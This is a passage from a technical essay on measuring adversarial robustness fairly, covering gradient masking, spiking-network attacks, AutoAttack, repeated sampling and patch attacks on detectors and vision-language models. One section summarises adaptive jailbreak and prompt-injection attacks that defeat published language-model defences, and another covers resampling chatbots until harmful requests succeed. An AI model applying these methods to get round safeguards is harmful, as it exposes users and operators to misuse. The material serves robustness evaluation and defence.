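The adversarially trained targets look 15 points more robust when the images come from ordinary sources, but 13 points less robust when they come from adversarially trained sources. The targets were the same in both rows, so differences in their clean accuracy can't explain the reversal. Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training gives models similar internal features, and therefore a shared weakness. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, so the numbers might differ for smaller perturbations.

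A shared set of attacked inputs is still the right test if the real threat is a fixed object, such as a printed poster that every car passes. But it can't show which car's vision system would be harder to defeat with a poster designed for that system. Testing several driving models with a patch optimised on one of them has the same limit.

Running the same attack procedure on each model, with the same number of queries, removes the advantage a model gets from being unlike the source model in a transfer attack. The results support a claim about an attacker who uses that method and that many queries, but not a general claim about architecture, because a procedure can work well on one design and badly on another.

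The broadest claim requires the strongest attack that the evaluator can find for each model. The attacks must have the same goal, perturbation budget and level of access, but they can use different methods. This approach can be unfair, because an evaluator who spends a month attacking a rival's model and an afternoon attacking their own will probably find the rival's model weaker. The evaluator should therefore record how many methods and settings they tried on each model, and try every promising method on all of them.

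### How a model can defeat an attack without being robust

Most strong attacks on image models use gradients. The gradient shows, for each pixel, which direction of change would increase the model's error and how quickly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method, takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back inside the perturbation budget if it has gone too far, and repeats. If the gradient is zero or wrong, PGD can fail to find a successful change even when one exists.

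A simple example is a model that first rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of ten. Changing a value from 42 to 43 has no effect, because both round to 40, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But changing it from 42 to 46 moves the rounded value from 40 to 50. An attacker who can change each value by up to eight can therefore still alter what the model receives, so the model remains vulnerable even though PGD fails.

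Large output scores can have the same effect. A classifier gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right category scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, its probability is about 87%, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, has a useful gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change their order, so every image keeps its label and the model is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the right category is now so close to 100% that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero.

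A model with random components processes the same image differently each time, so its gradient varies, and an attack step that helps on one run may not help on the next. Attackers usually average the gradient over many runs, but Croce and colleagues warn that this is not always enough. Some other models solve an optimisation problem for every image, so calculating their gradient takes a lot of computation. RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, use random components or solve an optimisation problem in this way, because no standard attack works reliably on all of them. This rule keeps the leaderboard's results reliable, but an evaluator comparing architectures may want to test exactly those models.

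### A ranking that reversed when the attack improved

Spiking neural networks show how much this can matter. A neuron in an ordinary network outputs a number that varies smoothly with its input. A spiking neuron accumulates its input until the total crosses a threshold, then outputs a spike. The output jumps from 0 to 1, so its true gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

To train or attack such a network, researchers replace the jump with a smooth curve when they calculate gradients. One common replacement, called a surrogate gradient, is

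*h*(*x*) = *α* / (2[1 + (π*αx*/2)²]),

where *x* is the neuron's distance from the threshold and *α* controls how sharp the curve is. With *α* = 2, the slope is 1 at the threshold and about 0.09 at a distance of 1. With *α* = 10, it is 5 at the threshold and only 0.02 at the same distance. A sharper curve is closer to the real jump, but it gives the attacker almost no information about neurons far from the threshold.

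*Attacking the Spike* (2022) tested seven surrogate gradients and found large differences in attack success between the best and the worst. The worst one varied between experiments, so an evaluator couldn't know in advance which one to avoid. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) says that attacks commonly use the same surrogate gradient as training, and warns that this can give a false sense of security. It instead tries several surrogates in turn until one succeeds.

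Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, went further and adjusted the curve for each neuron and each image during the attack. In the simplest version, *α* is a constant divided by the neuron's recent average distance from the threshold. Neurons that stay close to the threshold get a sharp curve, and those that stay far away get a wide one. The group compared this method, called ASSG, with earlier ones on networks with three types of spiking neuron. The networks otherwise shared a design and a training method, and the attacks used the same optimiser. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

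| Neuron type | HART, an earlier attack | Surrogate gradient from training | ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF-2 | 73.5% | 73.2% | 82.4% |
| IF | 65.2% | 76.5% | 90.5% |
| PSN | 43.4% | 78.6% | 98.6% |

PSN looks by far the most robust of the three models under HART, but ASSG fools it almost every time and reverses the ranking. The networks had similar clean accuracy, between 77% and 80%, so which images were counted can't explain the reversal. HART's formulas come from one specific neuron model, but PSN works differently, with no fixed threshold and no reset after each spike. Two other earlier attacks couldn't run on PSN at all.

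The attack mattered much less when Wang and colleagues compared four training methods on one architecture. On CIFAR-10, the methods ranked in the same order under all six ways of calculating gradients, although the success rates differed by more than 20 points. On the harder CIFAR-100, the only methods that changed places were within about two points of each other. This fits the formula above. Attacks probably fall short by similar amounts on models that share an architecture, so the shortfalls largely cancel, but they may fall short by different amounts on models with different components. Comparisons of architectures therefore need stronger attacks than comparisons of training methods do.

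The networks in the table were trained on adversarial images made with only five steps of PGD and an ordinary surrogate gradient. If that attack worked badly on PSN, the PSN network may have had little useful adversarial training. The table therefore doesn't establish that PSN neurons are inherently fragile.

The same doubt applies to *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025), which reports that an undefended SEW-ResNet, a spiking design, resisted attacks about as well as several specially defended models, while the similar Spiking-ResNet did not. The paper links the difference to sparse gradients, in which many values are zero, and notes that these tend to hinder an attacker's search. That explanation is as consistent with a weak attack as with a robust model. Wang and colleagues used an adversarially trained SEW-ResNet for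 their main tests, and their improvements to the attack raised the ASR from 75.4% to 88.4%.

### AutoAttack and why it works only for classifiers

For ordinary classifiers, the standard answer to these problems has been AutoAttack, which RobustBench runs on every model. It combines four attacks:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same method with a loss that output scaling can't affect.
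3. An attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and relies only on the model's outputs.

Each attack runs only on the images the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. This is stricter than averaging the attacks' success rates. If two attacks each break a different 30% of the images, the average is 30%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 60%. Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

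The second attack's loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where a logit is a category's score before conversion into a probability:

DLR = −(*z*_right − *z*_best wrong) / (*z*_1st − *z*_3rd).

The loss is the highest wrong category's score minus the right category's score, divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the right category scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. The attacker tries to raise the loss above zero, at which point a wrong category has the highest score.

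AutoAttack is hard to improve on for the models it suits. When researchers ran an additional attack on RobustBench's leading small-image model in 2021, the model's robust accuracy fell only from 66.58% to 66.56%. But RobustBench had already excluded the models that are hardest to attack with gradients.

The DLR loss also assumes that the model returns one list of scores, with one right answer and at least three categories. A yes-or-no predicate has only two answers, so it has no third score for the denominator. A detector returns many boxes, each with its own scores, and the attacker may need to suppress several overlapping boxes to hide one person. Detectors also often discard duplicate boxes in a final step that gradients can't pass through. A VLM produces a list of scores for each word, and each word affects the scores for the next. Many different sentences would count as a failure, so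 no single score represents the right answer.

An evaluator who compares detectors with VLMs therefore needs a separate attack objective for each, as in the study described in the next section. The attacks are then no longer identical, so the evaluator has to show in some other way that they are comparably strong.

### Attacks adapted to the model

A fixed attack can make a language model's defences look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often using a fixed collection of old attacks or a general-purpose search with a small computing budget. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defence, most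 of the success rates rose above 90%. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, for example, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adapted search 96%.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affected the result. One defence runs the model twice with different instructions and checks whether it takes the same actions both times. A search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this defence and 95% of the time with full information about how it worked. If attackers know more about one model than the other, the two models' ASRs belong to different threat models.

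Strong attacks alone do not make results comparable. Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original test procedure, so they warn against using their figures to rank the defences. Their study supports the conclusion that none of the 12 defences is reliable, but ranking them would also require a shared task.

### Check whether the attack was strong enough

Some simple checks can reveal that an attack is too weak for a particular model, but no test can prove that an attack is the strongest possible.

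The evaluator should first plot success against effort for every model. Here is an invented example with two models:

| Queries per scene | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 54% |

The two models are practically equal at 10,000 queries, but B takes longer to attack, so an evaluator who stopped at 100 queries would report that B was much more robust. Stopping each attack when it levels off gives a better estimate of worst-case robustness than giving both models the same number of queries. The evaluator might continue until doubling the number of queries adds less than one percentage point to the attack's success rate, and should apply the same rule to every model.

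Ten steps of PGD are often too few. Wang and colleagues found that, with 100 steps each, two earlier attacks on spiking networks did worse than the basic method they were meant to improve on. The papers that introduced those attacks had compared success after ten steps, and the new study suggests that the attacks may only have progressed faster at the start. Even after 1,000 steps, success was still rising slightly for every optimiser tested. Success may never level off completely, so it helps to report the last increase along with the final rate.

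The evaluator can also check an attack by enlarging the perturbation budget. If the attacker can change every pixel as much as they like, they can replace the photograph with plain grey, and no model can find the pedestrian in it. The attack's success rate should therefore approach 100% as the budget grows. If it levels off at 70%, either the attack is failing or the model is answering "yes" without using the image. For a patch attack, the evaluator can enlarge the patch until it covers the pedestrian. These large budgets are only for checking the attack, and the reported comparison should use a realistic one, since hiding the pedestrian completely would make all the models look equally weak.

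The evaluator should also try an attack that works differently. An attacker who can calculate gradients has more information than one who can only submit images and read the answers, so a gradient attack should normally do at least as well as an attack without gradients. If Square Attack or a transfer attack beats it, the gradients are probably misleading. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* tested its spiking networks with Square Attack at several query limits. For language models, people can provide the second attack. On a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while competition participants collectively succeeded every time.

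The evaluator should count a scene as a failure if either of two attacks succeeds on it, and do this for every model. A newer attack isn't always stronger than an older one. ASSG had an attack success rate (ASR) of 62.8% on a spiking network that converts each image into random spikes, slightly below HART's 63.6%. The same type of network without the random conversion had an ASR of 88.4%. The random conversion may have made the network more robust or the attacks less effective. The attacks on the random version also ran for only 50 steps instead of 100, so this comparison can't distinguish between the two.

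### Repeated attempts

A model that chooses its words partly at random can give a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. An attacker who can try again needs only one success, so the number of attempts is part of the attack's strength.

Suppose system A has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt in every scene, and its attempts are independent. System B always fails in 5% of the scenes and never in the others.

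| Attempts per scene | System A: scenes with at least one failure | System B: scenes with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |

The figures for A come from 1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. In general, if each attempt on scene *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the expected attack success rate after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k* over all scenes.

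A and B are the two extremes. As *pᵢ* grows, the expression rises steeply and then flattens, so for a given one-attempt ASR, the ten-attempt ASR is highest when every scene has the same probability and lowest when each probability is either 0 or 1. If attempts are independent, any system with a one-attempt ASR of 5% must therefore have a ten-attempt ASR between 5% and 40%, but its position in that range can't be determined from the one-attempt ASR alone.

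Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in real chatbots. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings, some of which made the choice of words more random. The average ASR for a single response stayed at about 0.2, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose steadily with randomness. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which was enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

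This explains much of the gap between the two jailbreaking methods mentioned earlier, which scored 0.89 with 392 attempts per request and 0.31 with one. The second method produces up to 500 altered prompts as it searches, but the study tested only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of them.

They also tested how often requests succeed without any jailbreaking method. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in an earlier study, and collected 50 highly random responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The earlier study reported 31% with one response per request, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaking methods, which had about 50 attempts. Most of the other methods scored below 60% on this model. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not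 exactly comparable, but any more elaborate attack should have to beat resampling.

Repeated attempts also produce more false positives, so the evaluator should check the converter at the number of attempts used in the final comparison. If its errors are independent, a converter that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers has an 18% chance of flagging at least one of ten safe answers.

Showing a model the same attacked image repeatedly can help the attacker against some architectures but not others. A typical detector gives the same boxes each time, while a VLM with random word choice may give different answers. If both have a one-attempt ASR of 5%, the detector will still have 5% after ten attempts, but the VLM may have up to 40%. The difference is real if the attacker can show the same image repeatedly and the VLM runs with those settings in practice. To compare how the models process images,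 the evaluator can turn off random word choice where possible. Creating ten different attacked images per scene would also give the attacker ten real attempts at both models.

The right rate to report depends on the harm. If one success is enough to cause the harm, as when a chatbot reveals dangerous instructions, the evaluator should report the share of cases with at least one success. If every failure is a separate accident, the average rate per attempt matters more. A and B would both produce about 50 failures in 1,000 passes through equally common scenes, although B's would all happen in the same few scenes.

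The evaluator can calculate results for several attempt counts from one set of recorded attempts. If *c* of the *n* attempts in a scene succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With one success in 20 attempts, the chance for ten attempts is 50%. Averaging these values over all scenes gives the ASR for *k* attempts, and the evaluator can report it for one, ten and 50 attempts if each scene has at least 50 records.

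### Equal cost

An evaluator could also give each attacker the same amount of money or computing time. This is useful when the models need completely different attacks, because a gradient step on a detector and a query to a VLM have no other common unit. It also answers the practical question of which model takes more money or computing time to break.

The same number of attack steps can take much longer on one model than on another. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, timed several attacks on robust classifiers using one graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, 100 steps with cross-entropy took 272 seconds for one network and 1,370 seconds for a larger network of the same family. If both attacks had stopped after 272 seconds, the larger network would have faced only about 20 steps, and it would probably have looked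 more robust simply because it was slower.

Equal running time doesn't guarantee equal strength either. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked one classifier for about 648 seconds with each of two methods. Its robust accuracy was 37.4% with plain cross-entropy, but 31.4% with a method that started with cross-entropy and then switched to the DLR loss. An attack that took about five times as long reduced it only slightly further, to 31.3%. If an evaluator used the better method on one model and the worse one on another, a six-point gap could appear between equally robust models.

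Nasr and colleagues object on principle to limiting the attacker's computation. They wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break, so they assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of GPUs does not provide the kind of security that cryptography does. They accept that computational difficulty can protect a system, but only when breaking it requires more computation than current technology can provide.

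That objection is convincing for claims about worst-case robustness. For other claims, computing time is still worth reporting, since an attack that takes a day per image threatens a printed poster more than a live video feed. The evaluator can plot attack success against computing time for each model and continue until the curves level off. The plot then shows both the worst known result and the time needed to reach it. That time should include tuning the attack as well as the final run, and the hardware should be reported with it, because a faster machine does more computation in the same time.

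## Count failures against the right baseline: detectors and vision-language models on one task

Suppose model A finds the pedestrian in 95 of 100 scenes without an attack and in 57 under attack, while model B finds it in 70 and 49. A has the higher robust accuracy, 57% against 49%. But B has the lower attack success rate (ASR) if we count only the scenes each model got right without an attack, because the attack made B fail in 21 of 70 (30%) and A in 38 of 95 (40%).

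Robust accuracy measures how often a system finds pedestrians under attack, and by that measure A is the better choice for a carmaker. Attack success rate (ASR), counted over the cases a model first answered correctly, measures the share of those answers that the attack turns wrong. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended classifiers, uses this ASR because robust accuracy depends on clean accuracy as much as on robustness. The two measures are equivalent for a model with 100% clean accuracy, because ASR is then one minus robust accuracy.

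Attack success rate alone, however, can make a weak model look robust. A model that detects only the most obvious pedestrians may still detect most of them under attack, because obvious pedestrians are probably the hardest to hide. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends also reporting clean accuracy, since a defence that badly damages ordinary performance may not be worth having if attacks are rare.

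### Answers that an attack corrects

An attack can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, call the frequency of this the accidental correction rate (ACR) and report it with three older measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | Right answers | All cases |
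| ASR | Right answers that became wrong | Cases first right |
| Fooling rate | Answers that changed | All cases |
| ACR | Wrong answers that became right | Cases first wrong |

If a model calls a van a truck and an attack changes the answer to "bus", only the fooling rate goes up. The other three are linked:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR) + (1 − clean accuracy) × ACR.

The last term can be large. In one test by Jeong and colleagues, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% under a transfer attack. The attack made 15.0% of the right answers wrong and corrected 15.3% of the wrong ones. An evaluator with only the two accuracies would calculate an ASR of (76.3 − 68.5) / 76.3, or about 10%, which is a third lower than the actual 15.0%. The figures of 40% and 30% for models A and B are correct only if the attack corrected no wrong answers.

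RobustBench avoids the problem because its definition lets the attacker leave a picture unchanged, so a picture the model already gets wrong never counts as robust. Corrections matter when the evaluator adds the same patch to every scene, regardless of the model's first answer.

The choice of baseline also matters more for weak models. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish adversarial examples that change the model's answer from those that make that answer wrong. They note that the two definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and small changes to the image. The definitions differ more for a model like the one in the study described below, which finds only a quarter of the pedestrians even without an attack.

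### A harmless patch as the baseline

A patch worn on the chest hides part of the person, so a detector may miss the person even if the patch is plain grey. To measure the effect of the adversarial pattern itself, the evaluator needs a control patch of the same size, in the same place, without the pattern.

*Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) used a white patch as the control in its attacks on YOLOv3, an object detector. Its attack success rate (ASR) for each image is the proportion by which the number of detected objects falls when the adversarial patch replaces the white one. Other plain colours gave much the same results. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) compared its patches with several controls, including plain grey, a random pattern and whichever single colour did the most damage. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle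 Detection* (2026), control patches generally did less damage than optimised ones, which suggests that the pattern caused most of the harm.

The evaluator can use the control in more than one way, and the choice can decide which model looks weaker. Here is an invented example with 100 images per model, in which the adversarial patch also breaks every image that the grey patch breaks:

| | Model A | Model B |
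|---|---|---|
| Person lost under the grey patch | 40 | 0 |
| Person lost under the adversarial patch | 70 | 40 |
| ASR without a control | 70% | 40% |
| ASR minus the grey patch's failure rate | 30% | 40% |
| ASR among images that survive the grey patch | 30 of 60 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The first rate blames the pattern for failures that any patch would cause. Subtraction has the opposite fault, because A had only 60 images left to lose and the pattern broke half of them. The last rate is the conditional attack success rate (cASR), which Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, introduced to compare detectors with VLMs. If *G* is the set of images in which the model still finds the person under the grey patch, and *fᵢ* is 1 when it fails on image *i* under the adversarial patch, then

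cASR = (1/|*G*|) Σ *fᵢ*, summed over the images in *G*.

Liang and colleagues give another reason for the control. When a patch covers the middle of a person's body, a model that draws tight boxes may lose the required overlap, while a model that draws loose boxes may keep it. An uncontrolled ASR would penalise the first model for drawing tighter boxes.

### Eleven models, one question

The study compares six detectors with five VLMs of at most four billion parameters, small enough to run on the computer in a robot or car. Three detectors have a fixed list of categories. The other three are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a short text describes, in this case "person". The VLMs take a written request and output the coordinates of a box.

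Detectors and VLMs are both judged on whether they put a box on the person. Liang and colleagues used only images containing exactly one person, because VLMs usually return a single box, and removed by hand any with extra people that the labels had missed. They trained the patches on 1,324 images from three collections and tested them on another 331. They also tested them on 999 images from Waymo, a self-driving car company, which show pedestrians from a moving vehicle.

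Every box was converted to the same coordinate format. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half the total area the two covered. Malformed answers counted as failures. If a model returned several boxes, one correct box was enough. Detectors also needed a confidence threshold, which was 0.5 for those with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for open-vocabulary detectors, following common practice for each type.

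Each model faced a patch optimised on that model, with full access to it and the same number of training passes. The patch was a square in the middle of the person, half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. Liang and colleagues added it digitally and never printed it, so "physical" in their title describes the kind of attacker, not the test. Because the models have no common internal score for "there is a person here", each type needed its own objective:

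| Type of model | What the patch tries to lower |
|---|---|
| Detector with a fixed list | The highest "person" confidence of any candidate box |
| Open-vocabulary detector | The highest similarity between any region and the text "person" |
| VLM | The probability of the token that opens the person's box |

Finally, they divided the failures into three types. In an omission, the model returns no valid box. In a substitution, it returns a box that overlaps the patch by at least 0.5. A displacement is any other box that misses the person.

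### How often the models failed, and how

The next table gives the results in percent. The first four numeric columns cover the 331 test images, and the last two cover the Waymo images. "Box token" marks VLMs whose answer opens with a special box token, and "free text" marks those that write coordinates as ordinary text.

| Model | Type | cASR | Omission | Substitution | Displacement | Waymo cASR | Waymo omission |
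|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Fixed list | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| YOLO26s | Fixed list | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| RT-DETRv2 | Fixed list | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 80.4 | 61.2 |
| GDINO-Tiny | Open vocabulary | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 62.1 | 8.8 |
| GDINO-Base | Open vocabulary | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 1.4 |
| YOLO-World | Open vocabulary | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
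| InternVL3-2B | VLM, box token | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 35.4 | 4.6 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM, box token | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM, free text | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM, free text | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM, free text | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

The detectors range from 18.2% to 78.3% and the VLMs from 9.2% to 57.7%. Liang and colleagues conclude that compact VLMs can be as vulnerable as detectors, and that robustness depends more on the individual model than on its family. The first conclusion is safe even if the comparison is flawed, because a successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable. On the 41 test images from a collection of people in patterned T-shirts, the attack made InternVL3 and the two YOLO models with fixed lists miss every person they had found with the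 grey patch.

The average cASR is 57% for the detectors and 31% for the VLMs, but this gap comes almost entirely from the three free-text VLMs, which average 15%. The two VLMs with a box token average 56%, about the same as the detectors, so the lower VLM average doesn't show that VLMs are more robust as a family.

Liang and colleagues attribute this to the output format. In a VLM with a box token, that single token determines whether the model outputs a box, so an attack can remove the whole box by lowering the token's probability. A free-text model has no such token and writes coordinates whether or not it detects the person, so the attack can only make them wrong. The failures on the 331 images fit this explanation. At least 96% of those from InternVL3 and PaliGemma were omissions, while Qwen3-VL and LFM2.5 never omitted a box.

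Only half of this pattern held on the Waymo images. The free-text models still omitted nothing, but omissions made up only 13% of InternVL3's failures, down from 98%, and most of its other failures were misplaced boxes. PaliGemma also omitted far fewer boxes, although omissions still made up 58% of its failures. A lower cASR on Waymo doesn't show that a model is more robust there, because the patches were trained on other kinds of photos and may have worked less well on street scenes.

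### Which failures are more dangerous

Liang and colleagues argue that omissions are the least dangerous type of failure, because a system can identify a missing box as an error, while a misplaced box looks like any other. This is true for a robot searching for a person who is certainly there. It is less convincing for a car, because an empty road also produces no boxes. A car could identify an omission only if it had other evidence of a pedestrian, such as a detection a moment earlier.

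They consider substitution arguably the worst type, but its harm also depends on how the system is used. A box on a patch on someone's chest is at least in the right direction, so a car might still brake. But if the person's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, the patch is only 20 pixels tall. A system that estimates distance from box height would then place a pedestrian 10 metres away at 50 metres. Reporting the three types separately lets readers judge the harm for themselves.

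### An objective that suits some output formats better

The free-text models' low rates may reflect the attack more than the models' robustness. An attack that tries to prevent the model from outputting a box works well against a model with a box token but is poorly suited to one that always writes coordinates. The shortfall *d*(*m*) is therefore probably larger for the free-text models.

In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) measured how much the objective matters for two VLMs that read a screenshot and write the coordinates to click. They kept the perturbation budget and number of steps the same, and counted only tasks the model had solved without an attack.

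| What the attack tries to do | OS-Atlas | UGround |
|---|---|---|
| Make the text of the right coordinates less likely | 37.9% | 27.1% |
| Disrupt the model's internal encoding of the image | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Move the click as far as possible | 75.1% | 72.9% |

Making the correct text less likely is a poor way to move a click. If the correct coordinate is 412, the attack can succeed at this by making the model write 413, which is still on the same button. To move the click far, the attack has to change the first digit. With an attack objective suited to coordinates, the gap between the two models shrank from 11 percentage points to two. Every answer under that attack was still a valid pair of coordinates, so all the failures were misplaced clicks rather than omissions.

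The ranking also depended on the attacker's goal. OS-Atlas was slightly less robust than UGround when any wrong click counted as a success, but more robust when the attacker had to move the click to one particular element. On that targeted task, the best attack objective succeeded 44.9% of the time on OS-Atlas and 62.7% on UGround.

An older study of MiniGPT-v2, a VLM that writes boxes as text, supports the same conclusion. In *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) report that the model gave a correct box for 81% of descriptions on average without an attack. An attack on the text of the box reduced this to 39%, and an attack on the image encoding reduced it to 23%.

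Both studies let the attacker make small changes to the whole image, so neither shows how well a better patch would work against Qwen3-VL or MiniCPM-V. But their results make it risky to call those models robust based on a suppression attack alone. Liang and colleagues list the use of a single attack objective as a limitation. An evaluator could train two patches for every model, including the detectors, one to remove the box and one to move it, and count an image as a failure if either patch succeeds. The zero omissions of Qwen3-VL and LFM2.5 would still be an advantage if a missing box were the only harm that mattered.

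The detectors also received larger images than the VLMs, 640 by 640 pixels rather than 448 by 448, or about twice as many pixels in total. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to several sizes and found that attacks on the larger versions needed less distortion to reach the same success rate. They did not use patch attacks, so the effect of image size here is uncertain, but the larger images could have made the detectors look weaker.

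### How the prompt and the thresholds change the ranking

Liang and colleagues tested each VLM's patch again with three rewordings of the request, without retraining the patch. This table gives the cASR for the prompt used in training and for all four prompts together:

| VLM | Training prompt | Lowest of four | Highest of four | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 28.0% | 57.7% | 40% |
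| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 39.2% | 57.0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 17.1% | 20.1% | 18% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 1.3% | 14.3% | 5% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 42.7% | 25% |

MiniCPM-V is the most robust of the eleven models on its training prompt, but only third among the VLMs by either its highest or its average rate. Its rate rose from 9.2% to 42.7% when a plainer request to identify the person replaced an instruction to output only the box and "nothing else". At 42.7%, it does worse than InternVL3 on InternVL3's best prompt. MiniCPM-V also omitted the box in 7 to 9% of images with the reworded prompts, so its near-zero omission rate depended partly on the wording as well as the output format.

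A lower rate with a new prompt is harder to interpret. InternVL3 may be harder to attack when the request is "Locate the person", or the patch may be overfitted to the original wording. Training a new patch for each prompt would show which explanation is right.

The detectors' results depend just as heavily on the confidence threshold. GDINO-Tiny's cASR was 4.5% at a threshold of 0.1, 63.6% at the standard 0.3 and 81.2% at 0.4. At 0.1, GDINO-Base had a cASR of 3.6%, lower than any VLM on its training prompt. The attack lowers the score of the person's box but doesn't always remove the box, so a low threshold can still keep it. Even at 0.1, though, YOLO11s failed on 67.2% of images.

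A low threshold also makes a detector report people who are not there, but this test has no empty scenes, so it misses those errors. The lack of empty scenes also favours free-text VLMs, because a model that always writes a box resembles a detector with its threshold close to zero. If the test included empty scenes, the evaluator could set each detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. For models that may refuse to answer, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* similarly suggests plotting clean accuracy against the refusal threshold.

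The required overlap matters most for the free-text models. When Liang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL's cASR rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, the highest of any model in the study. InternVL3's rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%, because a missing box counts as a failure at any threshold. Qwen3-VL therefore looks much more robust than InternVL3 at 0.5 but much less robust at 0.9.

The stricter standard counts even small errors as failures. A box of the right size overlaps the true box by 0.5 if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, but by 0.9 if it is shifted by about 5%. A 5% shift hardly matters for automatic braking. It is also unclear whether the adversarial pattern caused errors this small. A plain grey patch controls for hiding part of the body, but not for adding a vivid pattern, and any printed T-shirt might move the edge of a box slightly. The patches trained on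 VLMs contained shapes resembling text, so ordinary printed text would be a useful additional control, as would a random pattern like the one in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*.

The order of the models was more stable. It stayed broadly the same when Liang and colleagues varied the patch's width from a quarter of the person's shorter side to the full length of that side.

### Compare models on the same surviving images

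Each model's cASR is calculated over its own surviving images, and a weaker model may keep only the easy ones. In this invented example, model B finds nobody in the hard images when they contain the grey patch:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy images that survive the grey patch | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, broken by the adversarial patch | 6 | 12 |
| Hard images that survive the grey patch | 40 | 0 |
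| Of these, broken by the adversarial patch | 24 | 0 |
| cASR on the model's own survivors | 30% | 20% |
| cASR on the 60 images that both survive | 10% | 20% |

B looks more robust only because its score leaves out the hard images. On the images included in both models' scores, the attack makes B fail on twice as many as the other model.

The Waymo results are open to this problem. Without a patch, InternVL3 found 27.6% of the pedestrians and MiniCPM-V 51.1%, while Qwen3-VL and GDINO-Base found about 90%. With the grey patch, InternVL3 found the pedestrian in only 305 of the 999 images, and MiniCPM-V in only 366. MiniCPM-V's cASR of 9.6% means that it still found the pedestrian in about 331 of those 366 images under attack. Qwen3-VL's cASR was much higher, at 39.7%, but it found about 900 pedestrians without a patch. If it found more than 549 with the grey patch, it would still find more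 under attack than MiniCPM-V, not counting accidental corrections. Choosing between these two models is like choosing between models A and B at the start of this section.

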